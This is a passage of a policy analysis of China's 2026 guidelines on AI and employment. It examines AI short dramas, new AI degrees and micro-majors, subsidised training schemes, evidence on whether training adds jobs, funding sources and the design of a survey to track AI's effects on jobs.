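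Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that Nie Riming, of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, identified highly educated young people and middle-aged workers with little education as the two groups in most difficulty. About 70 per cent of unemployed young people are university graduates, and some of them could run an AI business. Lenders know that a laid-off factory worker in his fifties is a much less likely founder. He would also take on a legal risk, since the sole owner of a company is liable for its debts unless he can prove that he kept its money separate from his own. Nie called the government's measures comprehensive but said that employment is "ultimately a growth issue". This applies directly to a one-person company, because it first needs customers with money.

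### AI-made short dramas

Short dramas, also called microdramas, show what can happen when officials encourage people to enter a business that AI has made cheap. Viewers watch them on phones in episodes of a minute or two. The market was worth about 50 billion yuan in 2024, more than China's box office revenue. A few people can now make a series with AI video tools, without actors, sets or cameras.

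This work looked ideal to a government that wants start-ups. It suits graduates, needs little capital and produces something people already pay for. Officials subsidised it, and the People's Daily promoted it alongside data labelling and robot training, as Farquharson describes. The oversupply and the audience backlash came later.

Output can boom without a boom in employment, as a simple example shows. Suppose viewers and advertisers spend 100 million yuan a year on short dramas, and producers keep making series until revenue only just covers their costs. A live-action series costs 500,000 yuan and takes 50 weeks of work in total across the cast and crew. An AI series costs 50,000 yuan, much of it for computing and promotion, and takes four weeks of work. A full-time job is 50 weeks of work a year.

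| | Series a year | Full-time jobs | Subsidy (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live action only | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| AI only | 2,000 | 160 | 0 |
| AI only, with 10,000 yuan of subsidy per series | 2,500 | 200 | 25 |

AI multiplies the number of series by ten and cuts employment by a fifth. The subsidy brings employment back to 200, but each of the 40 extra jobs costs 625,000 yuan a year and disappears when the subsidy ends. The 200 workers are also not the same people as before, since an actor or lighting technician who worked on the live series can't necessarily write prompts for a video model.

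These invented figures hold total spending constant, which understates the jobs AI could support if cheaper production brings in new viewers or opens up foreign markets. But they are too favourable in another respect, because makers cannot know in advance how many rivals they will have. If excited founders made 4,000 AI series without a subsidy, each series would take in an average of 25,000 yuan, half of what it cost. Employment would look excellent for a few months, at 320 jobs, but founders' savings would be paying for half of it. If viewers grew tired and spent a fifth less, the market could support a fifth fewer jobs.

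Farquharson sees the later support for human actors as a partial correction after an experiment, similar to how Beijing deals with overcapacity in other industries, rather than a retreat from spreading AI. That seems right, since officials can protect some acting work and still want cheaper production. It leaves the young people who trained in AI video with less official favour, while they face at least as much competition as before.

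Local governments could have limited the damage by making grants for AI content depend on insurance payments for each recruit, as Hangzhou does with its hiring subsidy. A grant for each series rewards output, which AI makes almost free to increase. With the insurance condition, officials would have sent less money to studios with no staff, and would at least have known how many people they were helping to employ.

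## Courses and training: do they lead to jobs?

Nanchong, a city in Sichuan, runs free AI classes for unemployed people and new graduates. One subject is editing AI-made comic dramas, according to 央视新闻's *目标占比35%！我国加速壮大技能劳动者队伍* (2026). These dramas compete for viewers with other AI short dramas in a crowded market. Another subject is data labelling. Students who learn both skills well may still find few customers or employers.

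Under task 8 of the guidelines, schools and universities should teach more AI. Task 9 covers vocational training, mainly through the national campaign Skills Light Up the Future. Training, like certificates for new occupations, adds to total employment only if it fills posts that would otherwise stay empty or lets firms expand.

Long courses with close ties to employers can raise people's pay for years. The average course does much less, and in trials in developing countries it added about two jobs for every hundred trainees. Many of China's new AI courses are short, and many of the places are for people who already have work.

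### Faster changes to degree subjects

In the guidelines, the General Office encourages universities and vocational schools to change their subjects faster, and to move exceptionally fast in adding the AI subjects that employers need most. It also wants more degrees that combine AI with another field.

The education ministry approved AI as an undergraduate major at 35 universities in 2019, and by 2024 more than 500 offered it. The first students graduated in 2023, so employers have had only a few years to judge the degree. If 500 universities each produced 80 AI graduates a year, the total would be 40,000, or about 0.3 per cent of the class of 2026. Youth unemployment would hardly change even if they all found good jobs.

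A degree also normally takes four years, so a student who starts in September 2027 will graduate in 2031, when AI may do much of the work she trained for. In the 1970s, the American economist Richard Freeman described a related danger in his research on engineers. High starting salaries attract students to a subject, they all graduate about four years later, and the extra graduates push salaries down. Fewer students then choose the subject, and the shortage returns. Universities that open AI programmes because of today's talk of shortages could cause the same cycle.

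The June employment plan is meant to tie degrees more closely to jobs. Caixin Global reported that graduates' employment will become a main basis for allocating university resources and adjusting subjects and enrolment. This should shrink courses with poor prospects, but it also gives universities a reason to inflate their employment figures. The education ministry already has to forbid them from pressuring students to sign job contracts and from counting internship certificates as proof of employment.

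A raw employment rate is also a poor measure of what a degree adds, because AI programmes may attract stronger students. A fairer test would compare AI graduates, a year or two after they finish, with computing graduates who had similar entrance-exam scores.

### A micro-major in practice

Micro-majors are quicker to set up than degrees, and students keep their main subject. In 2021 Zhejiang University and other leading universities in eastern China launched an early one, AI+X, with companies including Huawei and Baidu. The X stands for the student's own field. The programme includes introductory courses, AI theory, specialised modules, practical work on algorithms, and electives that apply AI to other subjects. It leads to a certificate but not a second degree.

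An accounting student on a programme like this might learn basic coding, study how models are trained on data, and build a tool that flags suspicious invoices. Her accounting knowledge would help her judge which flags matter. The certificate could put her ahead of other applicants for an accounting job. Her employer would need more accountants only if it used such tools to win new business, for instance by offering cheap fraud checks to small firms.

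The Chinese Ministry of Education's "Double Thousand" programme, which began in March 2025, aims for at least 1,000 micro-majors and 1,000 vocational skills courses at universities and higher vocational schools. The ministry's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies in April, brings AI into that programme. If each of the 1,000 micro-majors, which can be in any subject, took 50 students a year, they would reach 50,000 students a year. Micro-majors could help those students considerably, but most graduates will look for work without one.

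### Lessons from companies

In Task 8, the government also asks leading technology companies to help write courses, train teachers and improve equipment. It wants students to spend time in firms and company engineers to teach in universities.

China Youth Daily visited a course of this kind in Beijing's Mentougou district in August. Students from North China University of Technology spent ten days learning to build applications with large language models. They signed up through the university's system, earned credits and had a chance of a company internship.

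Li Qianmo, who studies big data, used the course to build a system that finds, downloads and analyses academic papers. It took her six days with AI, and she said it would once have taken four to six months. But Li already had ten years of programming experience, so the course gave her something to show employers more than it taught her a new skill.

Wang Yiqiao, who taught the course, said students were splitting into two groups. Some follow new AI technology on their own initiative, while others paste in AI-written code and barely know how to use a code editor. Both groups can earn the credits, so an employer would learn more from their projects than from their credits.

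The internship may be worth more than the lessons, because it gives students experience that employers ask for. But it is harder to provide for every student. If a company has five internships for a class of 50, it will probably choose students like Li, who need the help least.

### AI for younger pupils

The April plan calls for AI lessons in all primary and secondary schools, with local governments setting the content and hours. Under the plan, universities should work towards making AI a basic course for all students, and vocational schools should update their traditional subjects. The plan also adds AI to the exams for new teachers. The ministry wants AI education at every stage of schooling and general courses for the public by 2030.

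None of this will affect the job market soon. A ten-year-old in 2026 will not look for a graduate job until about 2038, and by then the AI tools she learned to use at school will be long out of date. The plan sensibly gives some emphasis to creative thinking and solving complex problems, skills that should stay useful for longer.

Research on Chinese vocational high schools shows the risk of giving up general education for a fashionable technical subject. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues followed more than 10,000 students in two provinces, comparing those who took computing at vocational schools with similar students at academic schools. The vocational students ended up much worse at maths and no better at computing. They were also more likely to drop out, especially if they came from poor families or had low test scores. The study was published in 2016, before today's AI courses, but it is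 a good reason to test what students learn from those courses before adding more.

### Eleven million attendances

The Skills Light Up the Future programme subsidises training in many fields, including AI, elderly care and electric vehicles. Vice-minister Li Zhong told reporters in October that its AI training consists of general courses for all workers, digital engineer training for specialists and separate courses for students, according to the China Organisation and Personnel News.

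| Period | Subsidised training attendances |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than 11 million |
| January to September 2026 | More than 8 million |
| Target for 2026 to 2030 | 50 million, or 10 million a year |

The 2025 result comes from the Economic Information Daily. The 2026 figure comes from 邱 (2026), *前三季度 超800万人次接受补贴性培训*, and the target from 袁 (2026), *开局起步“十五五”丨人社部：“十五五”时期力争开展补贴性职业技能培训5000万人次*. The annual target is lower than the 2025 result, so the campaign can meet it without growing. Li said the ministry wants to improve quality as well as numbers (人民日报海外版, 2026, *今年前9个月，城镇新增就业1052万人*).

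The official total is measured in *renci*, or attendances, so someone who takes three courses in a year is counted three times. If the average trainee took one and a half courses a year, 10 million attendances would mean about 6.7 million people. The total also does not measure how many trainees found work.

The national totals do not separate AI from other subjects. AI was one of five special training drives for 2026, alongside courses for young people, migrant workers in care, electric-vehicle technicians and workers in the drone industry. Provincial plans give some idea of the scale. Jiangsu aims for more than 200,000 AI attendances a year, the Yangtze Evening Post reported in July. Zhejiang plans at least 2 million by the end of 2028, or roughly 670,000 a year. These plans include general courses and in-company training, some of which may not be subsidised, so they can't be used to work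 out AI's share of the 10 million.

Zhejiang's plan, as set out in 凤凰网's *3年200万人次！浙江7部门联合部署AI专项培训行动* (2026), gives a target for each main group.

| Group in Zhejiang | Minimum attendances over three years |
|---|---|
| Employees in industries vulnerable to AI | 1,000,000 |
| University students | 250,000 |
| Migrant workers, unemployed people, veterans and others who may struggle to find work | 250,000 |
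| Independent creators and would-be founders | 150,000 |
| Unemployed young people and young gig workers | 100,000 |
| Master craftspeople | 5,000 |

Half of the 2 million are for people who already have jobs. Their courses could succeed by helping them keep those jobs, but a placement rate would not measure that. The province would have to check whether trained employees were less likely to be dismissed than similar colleagues without training.

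Zhejiang also aims to produce at least 100,000 skilled AI workers and 6,000 digital engineers, together about five for every 100 planned training attendances. Most of the training will therefore teach people to use AI in ordinary jobs or to understand it.

### Training centres, online courses and contests

The General Office wants local governments to run AI courses at public training centres, company training sites and bases for highly skilled workers. Shared centres make sense for robotics because small training firms could not afford the machines. Jiangsu offers companies up to 1 million yuan towards a specialist public training centre or a master's workshop, and wants people to be able to train within 30 minutes of home.

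Online courses are much cheaper to expand. Three national platforms should add free AI courses for the public, and Jiangsu already had 251 AI courses online when it promised at least 50 more this year. But getting people to finish them is difficult. An Shenguo, in a commentary on the business site Huxiu, cites a median completion rate of 12.6 per cent for large open online courses.

A certificate may still help those who finish. In a trial on the American online-learning platform Coursera, Susan Athey and Emil Palikot studied more than 800,000 people who had just completed a technology or business course, and encouraged a randomly chosen group of them to show their certificates on the networking site LinkedIn. A year later, that group was 6 per cent more likely to report a new job. Everyone in the trial had finished a course, so the result measures the value of telling employers about it,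 not the value of the teaching.

Free courses also protect people from bad private ones. An retells a Caixin Weekly report about a class in Rugao, Jiangsu, where one student paid 20,000 yuan. About nine-tenths of the material was background on AI that anyone could find online, and the rest was interview practice. The student got a job as an AI trainer at a large internet company and credited the interview practice. Yang Lianxing, a professor at East China Normal University, wants regulators to act against courses that promise quick jobs or high pay and push students into loans. He also suggests making providers publish their course content, teachers, fees and promises of help finding work.

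Skills contests reach far fewer people than training courses do. At Jiangsu's latest provincial contest, 60 per cent of the 30 events were in AI. Winning an event may impress an employer, but most winners were probably employable already.

### How governments commission courses

Under Task 9, local governments are to keep two existing types of course close to what the AI market needs. In project-based training, the government commissions a whole course, often for a particular group. Shanghai's labour bureau uses a version that links four steps: identifying jobs, training, assessment and help with finding work. The city plans to subsidise 650,000 training attendances in 2026 across all subjects.

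This method suits new skills that have no official certificate. Zhejiang normally pays its subsidy only for a certificate on an approved list, but local governments can commission other courses as projects. Officials risk choosing a subject just before its market fills up, as Nanchong may have done with comic dramas. Jiangsu's courses for disabled people and older unemployed workers have a similar weakness. They concentrate on easy skills such as AI-assisted customer service and data labelling, and AI already does much of the simple labelling.

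In order-based training, an employer specifies the skills and intends to hire people who learn them. A robot company might ask a college to train 30 technicians on its own machines and promise to interview everyone who passes. The employer has a reason to make sure the course is useful. The order may still add fewer than 30 jobs, because without the program the company might have hired some of those people and trained them at its own expense. The company can also decide not to hire if sales fall before the course ends.

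The labour ministry is also building "skills chains" that link companies, training and assessment. By the end of September, 379 chains involving 3,190 companies had produced 280,000 training attendances. Even if all of these took place in 2026 and were subsidised, they would make up at most 3.5 per cent of the national total for the first nine months.

### From enrolment to job search

A 24-year-old in Ningbo who has lost her job as a shop assistant could go through Zhejiang's system like this.

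1. She finds an AI trainer course through the province's skills page on the payment app Alipay, and signs up herself. As a registered unemployed person, she can attend free evening or holiday classes.
2. The training provider registers the class on a provincial platform, where officials can monitor it until the final test. China Education Daily describes this as a closed loop.
3. She attends the lessons and takes the test.
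4. She sits the skill-level exam. If she passes, the course qualifies for a subsidy under the usual rules.
5. The labour authorities use a digital file on her skills and circumstances to send her suitable vacancies, according to Zhejiang Daily.
6. She applies for them, alongside everyone else.

This course is weakest at the last step, getting trainees into jobs. An order-based course would already have an employer waiting to hire them, but here the government promises only recommendations.

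Some provinces also pay training providers more when trainees find work. In Jiangsu the subsidy is 1,000 to 4,300 yuan per trainee, and a provider can earn up to 20 per cent more if half its trainees have stable work within six months. Fujian's labour department pays an extra 600 yuan for each trainee who finds a job after one of its priority courses, which must last at least 20 hours and lead to a recognised skill certificate. These payments give providers a reason to help trainees find work, but they also reward placements that would have happened without the course.

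### Placements and added jobs

Suppose 60 of 100 trainees find work, and 50 of those 60 would have found it without the training. The placement rate is 60 per cent, but the training has helped only ten people into work. If four of those ten took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have filled, total employment has risen by six.

The comparison below adds an invented second course, for long-term unemployed people. For both courses, four in ten of the added placements are in jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got.

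| Per 100 trainees | Recent graduates | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Find stable work within six months | 60 | 35 |
| Would have found it anyway | 50 | 15 |
| Helped into work by training | 10 | 20 |
| Posts others would have filled | 4 | 8 |
| Rise in total employment | 6 | 12 |
| Meets Jiangsu's 50 per cent condition | Yes | No |

The second course does twice as much for employment, but its provider gets no bonus. A provider can earn the bonus by enrolling people who hardly need the course. Jiangsu could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for groups that struggle to find work.

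The most reliable way to estimate how many trainees would have found work without the training is to choose them by lottery and compare them with the applicants who missed out. Organisers of China's popular AI courses could easily do this. In one Shenzhen neighbourhood, more than 600 residents competed for the first 90 places on a course in making AI comic dramas. If the organisers had drawn lots, they could have compared the two groups' incomes a year later.

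### What the best studies found

In 2017 the economist David McKenzie reviewed randomised trials in developing countries and found that vocational training raised employment by an average of about 2.3 percentage points. If the effect were the same in China, and each of the 10 million attendances a year were by a different jobless person, training would help about 230,000 more people into work. The true number would be lower, because many trainees already have jobs and some take several courses.

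Some programmes do much better than that average. Year Up, in the United States, gives disadvantaged young people about six months of training, often in computing or finance, followed by a six-month internship. Researchers randomly assigned about 2,500 applicants to the programme or to a comparison group that could look for help elsewhere. The programme raised earnings by thousands of dollars a year, and the gain was still there seven years later.

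Lawrence Katz and colleagues studied several American programmes that trained low-paid workers for particular industries, including computing. Randomised trials showed that the programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent. The programmes screened applicants, worked closely with employers, and taught both technical skills and how to behave at work. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid jobs rather than from increasing the number in work. Such training would help displaced workers avoid the worse jobs that Cai Fang fears they will end up in, even if it did little for total employment.

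China's order-based courses are the most similar to these programmes, but few of its AI courses are as long. The Shanghai labour bureau's basic course for "AI ambassadors" lasts 40 class hours, up to half of them online, and is open to unemployed people, flexible workers and students, among others. Year Up takes a year and cost about $28,000 per student, of which employers paid more than half. Jiangsu's highest subsidy is about $600.

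Cheap programmes can work for people already close to getting a job. In Poland, Athey and Palikot tested a programme that cost about 15 dollars per person and helped women build a portfolio of work to show technology employers. More women applied than the organisers could take, so the researchers chose participants at random. Within four months, 29 per cent of participants had found a technology job, compared with 20 per cent of those not chosen. A separate mentoring programme raised the share from 29 to 42 per cent. Neither effect faded over 12 months.

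This is encouraging for courses like the one in Mentougou, where students finish with a working project. But the trial measured moves into technology, and some of the women may have left other jobs to make that move. It also took place before AI agents could do much of a junior programmer's work.

Good evidence from China is scarcer. Benu Bidani and colleagues compared workers who retrained after losing their jobs in the economic reforms of the 1990s with similar workers who did not. Retraining helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang, a centre of heavy industry in the north-east. The researchers did not choose the trainees at random, so those who retrained may have been more motivated. Still, the difference between the cities suggests that a national campaign's best local results may be a poor guide to its overall effect.

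David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes from around the world. The average effect was close to zero in the first year and larger after two or three, especially for training. People on a course have less time to look for work, and a new skill may take a while to improve their job prospects. Jiangsu's six-month check could therefore miss some of the benefit. For AI courses, it could also overstate the lasting benefit, because skill with one tool may lose its value before the second year.

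### Are there enough vacancies?

Officials say China's main employment problem is a mismatch between workers' skills and what employers need. Li Zhong called training an important way to solve it, but a course can help someone into a job only if that job exists.

Both claims can be true. Suppose a city has 1,000 jobseekers and 800 vacancies, and 100 of those vacancies stay empty because nobody has the right skills. Employers hire 700 people, and 300 remain out of work. Training people in the missing skills would fill the last 100 vacancies, but 200 people would still have no job. With no vacancies left, further training could change who was out of work but wouldn't reduce the number.

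Recent figures suggest that a shortage of vacancies is a serious problem. In the three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival, 7 per cent more firms were recruiting on the job site Zhaopin than a year earlier, but there were 15 per cent fewer posts, according to An. Posts for people with little or no experience have been declining since October 2022, while those for mid-level and senior staff have grown.

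Employers want experience that few new graduates have. Forty hours of lessons won't provide it, but a six-month placement might. Officials therefore have good reason to spend more on internships and order-based courses, even if total attendance falls.

When vacancies are scarce, trainees are also more likely to take jobs that others would have got. A French experiment led by Bruno Crépon measured this effect for job-search help, not training. The researchers randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers in each area who were offered intensive help. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. Jobseekers in the same areas who were not offered it did worse than similar people in areas without the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. By the end of a year the gains had disappeared.

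Training can still help when demand for workers is weak. Card, Kluve and Weber found that employment programmes tend to have larger effects for people who join during a recession. Someone who would otherwise spend a year sending out applications gives up little by studying, and may be better prepared when hiring recovers. This argument is weaker if AI has removed entry-level jobs that a recovery would not bring back.

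Where people live also affects whether training leads to a job. An cites a survey in which about 72 per cent of employers in China's largest cities considered whether applicants could use AI tools, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in smaller cities. A Nanchong graduate who learns data labelling may have to move to Chengdu, about 200 kilometres away, to find an employer who wants the skill.

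## Who must act, who pays and how results will be measured

Public money pays for Nanchong's AI classes, so they are free for students. The General Office wants more such courses, as well as new occupations, open-source projects and loans for employers. But it left most decisions about these measures to ministries and local governments, and gave them no new budget.

Measures that already have a scheme, an organiser and a source of money are therefore the most likely to go ahead. It will be hard to tell whether they add jobs unless the government designs its planned survey of AI and employment to measure this.

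### How firmly the measures bind

The guidelines bind officials but not firms. The verbs in the full text also vary in strength.

| Type of wording | Main job-creation measures |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Run a support programme for AI start-ups; build open-source communities; publish new occupations and standards faster; guarantee small firms equal lawful use of data and algorithms |
| Encouragement or guidance | AI industries in the east, with labelling and device manufacturing inland; cheap digital tools; AI professional titles; faster changes to degree subjects |
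| Existing schemes | Special employment loans; the two national investment funds; start-up support; Skills Light Up the Future |

Even the instructions leave officials a lot of room. A ministry could meet the open-source instruction by setting up a few communities of any size. The word *yao* ("must") appears as a command only once in the seven job-creation tasks. It requires local governments that run project-based or order-based digital courses to keep them close to what the AI market needs, but no rule requires a county to run any.

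References to existing schemes are more useful to a business, though they sound weaker, because the rules are already in place. An AI company that qualifies for a special employment loan, for example, can apply to a bank under those rules.

The General Office set no job target, budget or deadline. It gave no quantity more specific than "a batch" of open-source projects and "a batch" of research centres on AI and employment.

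### Should there be targets?

This flexibility makes sense because nobody knows how many jobs AI will create by 2030, and a figure chosen now could soon look absurd. Zhang Jie, who argued in the Beijing Daily for managing the pace of AI, also assumes that the government can change course. A labour ministry official said in July that the ministry would adjust its measures based on experience, National Business Daily reported.

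A target would also be easy to meet without creating jobs. If Guiyang had to report 10,000 new AI jobs, the quickest way would be to give existing clerks the title of AI trainer.

Officials do have numerical targets for other goals, and may put those first when goals conflict. The Chongqing government's AI plan (重庆市人民政府, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, 2026) repeats the national 2030 target for the spread of AI devices and agents and sets its own target for the size of the industry. An official who helps a factory replace half its staff with AI contributes to both targets.

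In July the labour ministry, the planning agency, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration set dated targets in a joint document on using AI in employment and social security services. They aim to have about 20 uses in place this year and to explore about 50 high-value ones by 2027, according to the People's Daily overseas edition.

A national target for AI jobs would probably do more harm than good. Deadlines for new occupational standards, a named ministry for each task and a published annual report would be much harder to manipulate than a target, and would let the public see which promises officials had kept.

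### From Beijing to a local course

The General Office asked labour and planning departments at every level to coordinate the work, and told all regions and relevant departments to carry it out in line with local conditions. State Council documents often list the responsible ministries after each task, but this one does not.

The agencies will probably divide the work according to their existing duties. The labour ministry handles occupations, certificates, subsidised training and hiring subsidies. The planning agency helped set up the venture capital fund and oversees the National Data Administration, which chose the data-labelling bases. The industry ministry handles AI in factories and software, and the education ministry handles degrees and micro-majors.

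The labour ministry therefore has much of the responsibility for jobs but little control over investment. It can subsidise courses for robot technicians, but other departments decide which robot projects get state money. Sharing coordination with the planning agency could help, provided the agency is willing to change projects because of their effect on employment.

Provinces and cities then write their own versions. Shanghai's labour bureau issued a 2026–2030 employment and social security plan on 31 July, about three weeks after the ministry's plan became public. The bureau based it on the ministry's plan and the city's five-year plan, and sent it to every district government.

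Shanghai's "AI ambassador" course shows the last step, turning national support for AI training into a real course. In its notice, the labour bureau cites the AI Plus initiative as one reason for the course. The city's employment promotion centre updates the syllabus and exam questions and charges the cost to existing projects. Districts organise the classes, and existing city rules determine the subsidies. Shanghai could do this fairly easily because it already had people to run the course and a way to pay for it.

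Hunan's AI Plus plan of October 2025 is a less encouraging example. According to Geopolitechs, the province emphasised assessing AI's employment risks and directing innovation resources towards job creation, to reduce the impact on employment. All three points closely follow a sentence in the State Council's text. The plan made them provincial policy, but local officials still needed a way to assess projects and someone to do it. Seven months later, the labour department simply referred the Hunan man who asked about AI training to a national database.

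Hunan's plan came out about two months after the AI Plus initiative. At the same pace, the first provincial plans based on the October guidelines would appear around the end of December 2026. The planning agency's promises on 3 November did not specify a number of jobs. Until a province introduces new measures, its workers and businesses will depend on schemes that predate the guidelines.

### Who pays

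| Source of money | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|
| Central and local budgets | Training subsidies, start-up grants, interest subsidies |
| Unemployment insurance fund | Unemployment benefit, hiring subsidies, refunds to firms with few layoffs |
| Employers | Wages, in-company training, insurance contributions |
| Banks | Special employment loans, which firms must repay |

The finance ministry budgeted about 66.7 billion yuan for central employment subsidies in 2025. Local governments add their own money and spend the total on training, insurance subsidies, temporary public jobs and other support, so only part of it could go to people displaced by AI.

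The unemployment insurance fund has paid for large training drives before. In 2019 the government set aside 100 billion yuan from the fund's surplus for a three-year drive that aimed for at least 50 million subsidised attendances, which works out to at most 2,000 yuan per attendance. The labour ministry now has the same target, but over five years. At 2,000 yuan per attendance, that would cost 20 billion yuan a year.

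The fund is a risky source of money for retraining after a large AI shock. Employers and workers pay into it while people have jobs. If AI put many people out of work at once, contributions would fall just as benefit claims and the need for retraining rose.

Chinese rules also require employers to set aside 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of payroll for staff training, which comes to 1,200 to 2,000 yuan a year for a worker who earns 80,000 yuan. But a company has little reason to retrain someone for a job at another firm, and workers lose access to the money when they are dismissed. Bank loans are also a poor way to fund courses that bring the firm no income.

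### Is retraining underfunded?

Farquharson reports that Chinese economists see a gap between what retraining will cost and the money available. Their doubts about China's tax base apply here too.

The gap depends mainly on the length of the courses. Suppose AI displaces a million office workers, and each needs a six-month course that costs 10,000 yuan, plus 2,000 yuan a month to live on. The total would be 22 billion yuan, about a third of the central employment subsidies for 2025. Sending the same people on short 2,000-yuan courses with no living allowance would cost 2 billion yuan. China can afford short courses for almost everyone, but the longer ones with the best evidence behind them would require a much larger budget or far fewer students.

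One proposal in Farquharson's survey is a skills account for each worker, funded by the state, employers and the worker, which she would keep when she changed jobs. Employers fear paying to train someone who then leaves. The accounts would address this because every employer would contribute and could later hire people whom others had helped to train.

If each of the three paid in 300 yuan a year, a worker would have 4,500 yuan after five years. That is slightly more than Jiangsu's highest training subsidy, but less than half the cost of the six-month course above. A new graduate would have nothing in her account, even though entry-level jobs are among the most exposed to AI. The state could make a larger first payment for young people.

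Workers without a regular employer are a bigger problem. The Next Web gives a projection of about 320 million people in flexible employment this year, nearly half the workforce. Delivery platforms could contribute for their riders, but a self-employed stallholder would have to rely on the state and her own savings.

France has used individual training accounts for years. Many workers took courses, but fraudsters and aggressive sellers also targeted the money in the accounts, and in 2024 the government began charging most users a fee towards each course. China already has trouble with courses that promise quick AI jobs, so it would need to check providers before giving millions of people money to spend on training.

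Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the planning agency, uses the same name for a different idea. In a Study Times article translated by Geopolitechs, Gong proposes a national system of lifelong skills accounts, with "micro-credentials" and "credit banks", that would link people's learning to certificates and jobs. The accounts could help workers prove what they have learned, but would pay for courses only if the government also put money into them.

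### Steering innovation towards jobs

Task 7 is about employment risk, but it also contains the guidelines' broadest job-creation measure, under which officials should steer "innovation resources" towards areas with high potential to create jobs. The General Office does not define these resources, which could include research grants, computing vouchers, public data and state investment.

The State Council used almost the same wording in August 2025, Hunan adopted it that October, and the four ministries and agencies repeated it in July 2026. It is still unclear after four documents in 14 months who should judge a project's potential, or how.

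In July the four bodies also promised to speed up work on a system for assessing AI's impact on employment, so they are the most likely to judge the results. Gong wants indicators that track this impact by region, industry and occupation. These would help officials spot an industry in trouble, but a committee awarding grants also needs a forecast for each project. The employment-risk checks in task 7 could supply part of that forecast. However, they are meant to find likely job losses, and a project that threatens no jobs may not create any.

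Suppose a city has money to support one of two companies. The first makes warehouse robots and promises 200 jobs, but it would move 120 of them from a neighbouring city. Its robots would also replace 100 warehouse workers. The second promises 60 jobs making an AI hearing test for rural clinics that have never offered one.

If officials go by the promises, they will choose the robot maker and the country will lose 20 jobs, whereas the hearing-test company would add 60. The robots may still be worth supporting because they make warehouses more productive, but the city should not count them as job creation.

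Cai Fang argued in a 2025 journal article that law and policy should influence innovators' motives from the start of development. He wrote that reducing labour is not the only way to raise productivity, and that productivity is not the only purpose of innovation. A grant committee could apply this by asking what a product will let customers do that they cannot do now, and how many people they will need to do it.

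Forecasts will often be wrong, and applicants will exaggerate. A city could hold back part of a grant for two years, then pay it according to how many insured staff the company had added. That would discourage inflated promises, but it would not count jobs lost at the company's customers. Officials need a wider survey to measure those losses.

### What the survey should record

Under task 17, the government should carry out a special survey and keep tracking the spread of AI, the jobs it creates and replaces, and changes in the skills employers need. The General Office did not say which body will run the survey, how many firms and workers it will cover, or whether the results will be public.

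Job adverts already give some warning of falling demand for workers. The Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, which monitors recruitment in 300 cities, found that demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff fell by 10 to 30 per cent in the first eight months of 2025, Zhejiang Daily reported. Like other advert data, these figures do not measure hires.

The survey also needs a good measure of AI use. The share of industrial firms using large models or agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025, according to an official internet report cited by Zhejiang Daily. But use can range from one manager drafting emails with a chatbot to agents processing every order in a factory. Li and Wang call for better data on actual adoption and on how firms reorganise tasks, skills and posts around AI. They also want more research on flexible workers and entry-level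 jobs.

The survey must follow the same firms and workers over time to tell added jobs from renamed or relocated ones. If a company in Guizhou reported creating 100 posts for AI trainers, for example, this tracking could help show whether those jobs were added, renamed or relocated.

| What happened | Posts | Question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff got a new title | 35 | What did this person do a year ago? |
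| The company moved work from Hangzhou | 25 | Did it close posts at other sites? |
| The company hired people for extra work | 40 | How many people does it employ in total? |

Only 40 of the posts are new. If a client uses the finished model to replace 15 customer-service workers, the net gain is 25 jobs. The survey would include those 15 losses only if it also covered the company's clients.

Firms that compete with AI adopters can also lose jobs. Hengdian, a film-studio town in Zhejiang, hosted 1,499 short-drama crews from January to May 2026, at least 50 per cent fewer than a year earlier, as AI-made dramas spread rapidly. A survey of AI studios alone would count their new editors but miss the actors and lighting technicians who no longer had work.

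Some new AI jobs also disappear quickly. In November 2022 a Hangzhou man surnamed Zhou became a quality supervisor at a new technology company, where he checked and corrected an AI model's answers. Two years later the company decided that AI could do the checking. It cut his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month, then dismissed him in January 2025. A court awarded him more than 260,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal. A survey in 2023 would have counted his job as one created by AI, and only a later round would have shown that it was gone.

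Social insurance records could make this tracking cheaper, because they show when someone joins or leaves an employer. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the authorities plan to use them alongside data on industrial electricity use and mobile payments. But the records do not describe a worker's tasks, and they miss many people without a regular employer. The survey would need to include questions for those people about their hours, their earnings and whether they had lost a more secure job.

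The first round should take place soon, because firms are already adopting AI agents. If it is delayed until 2028, researchers will have to rely on managers' memories of what their staff did in 2026, and managers who received grants for creating AI jobs will have an incentive not to mention that some of those jobs used to be clerical.
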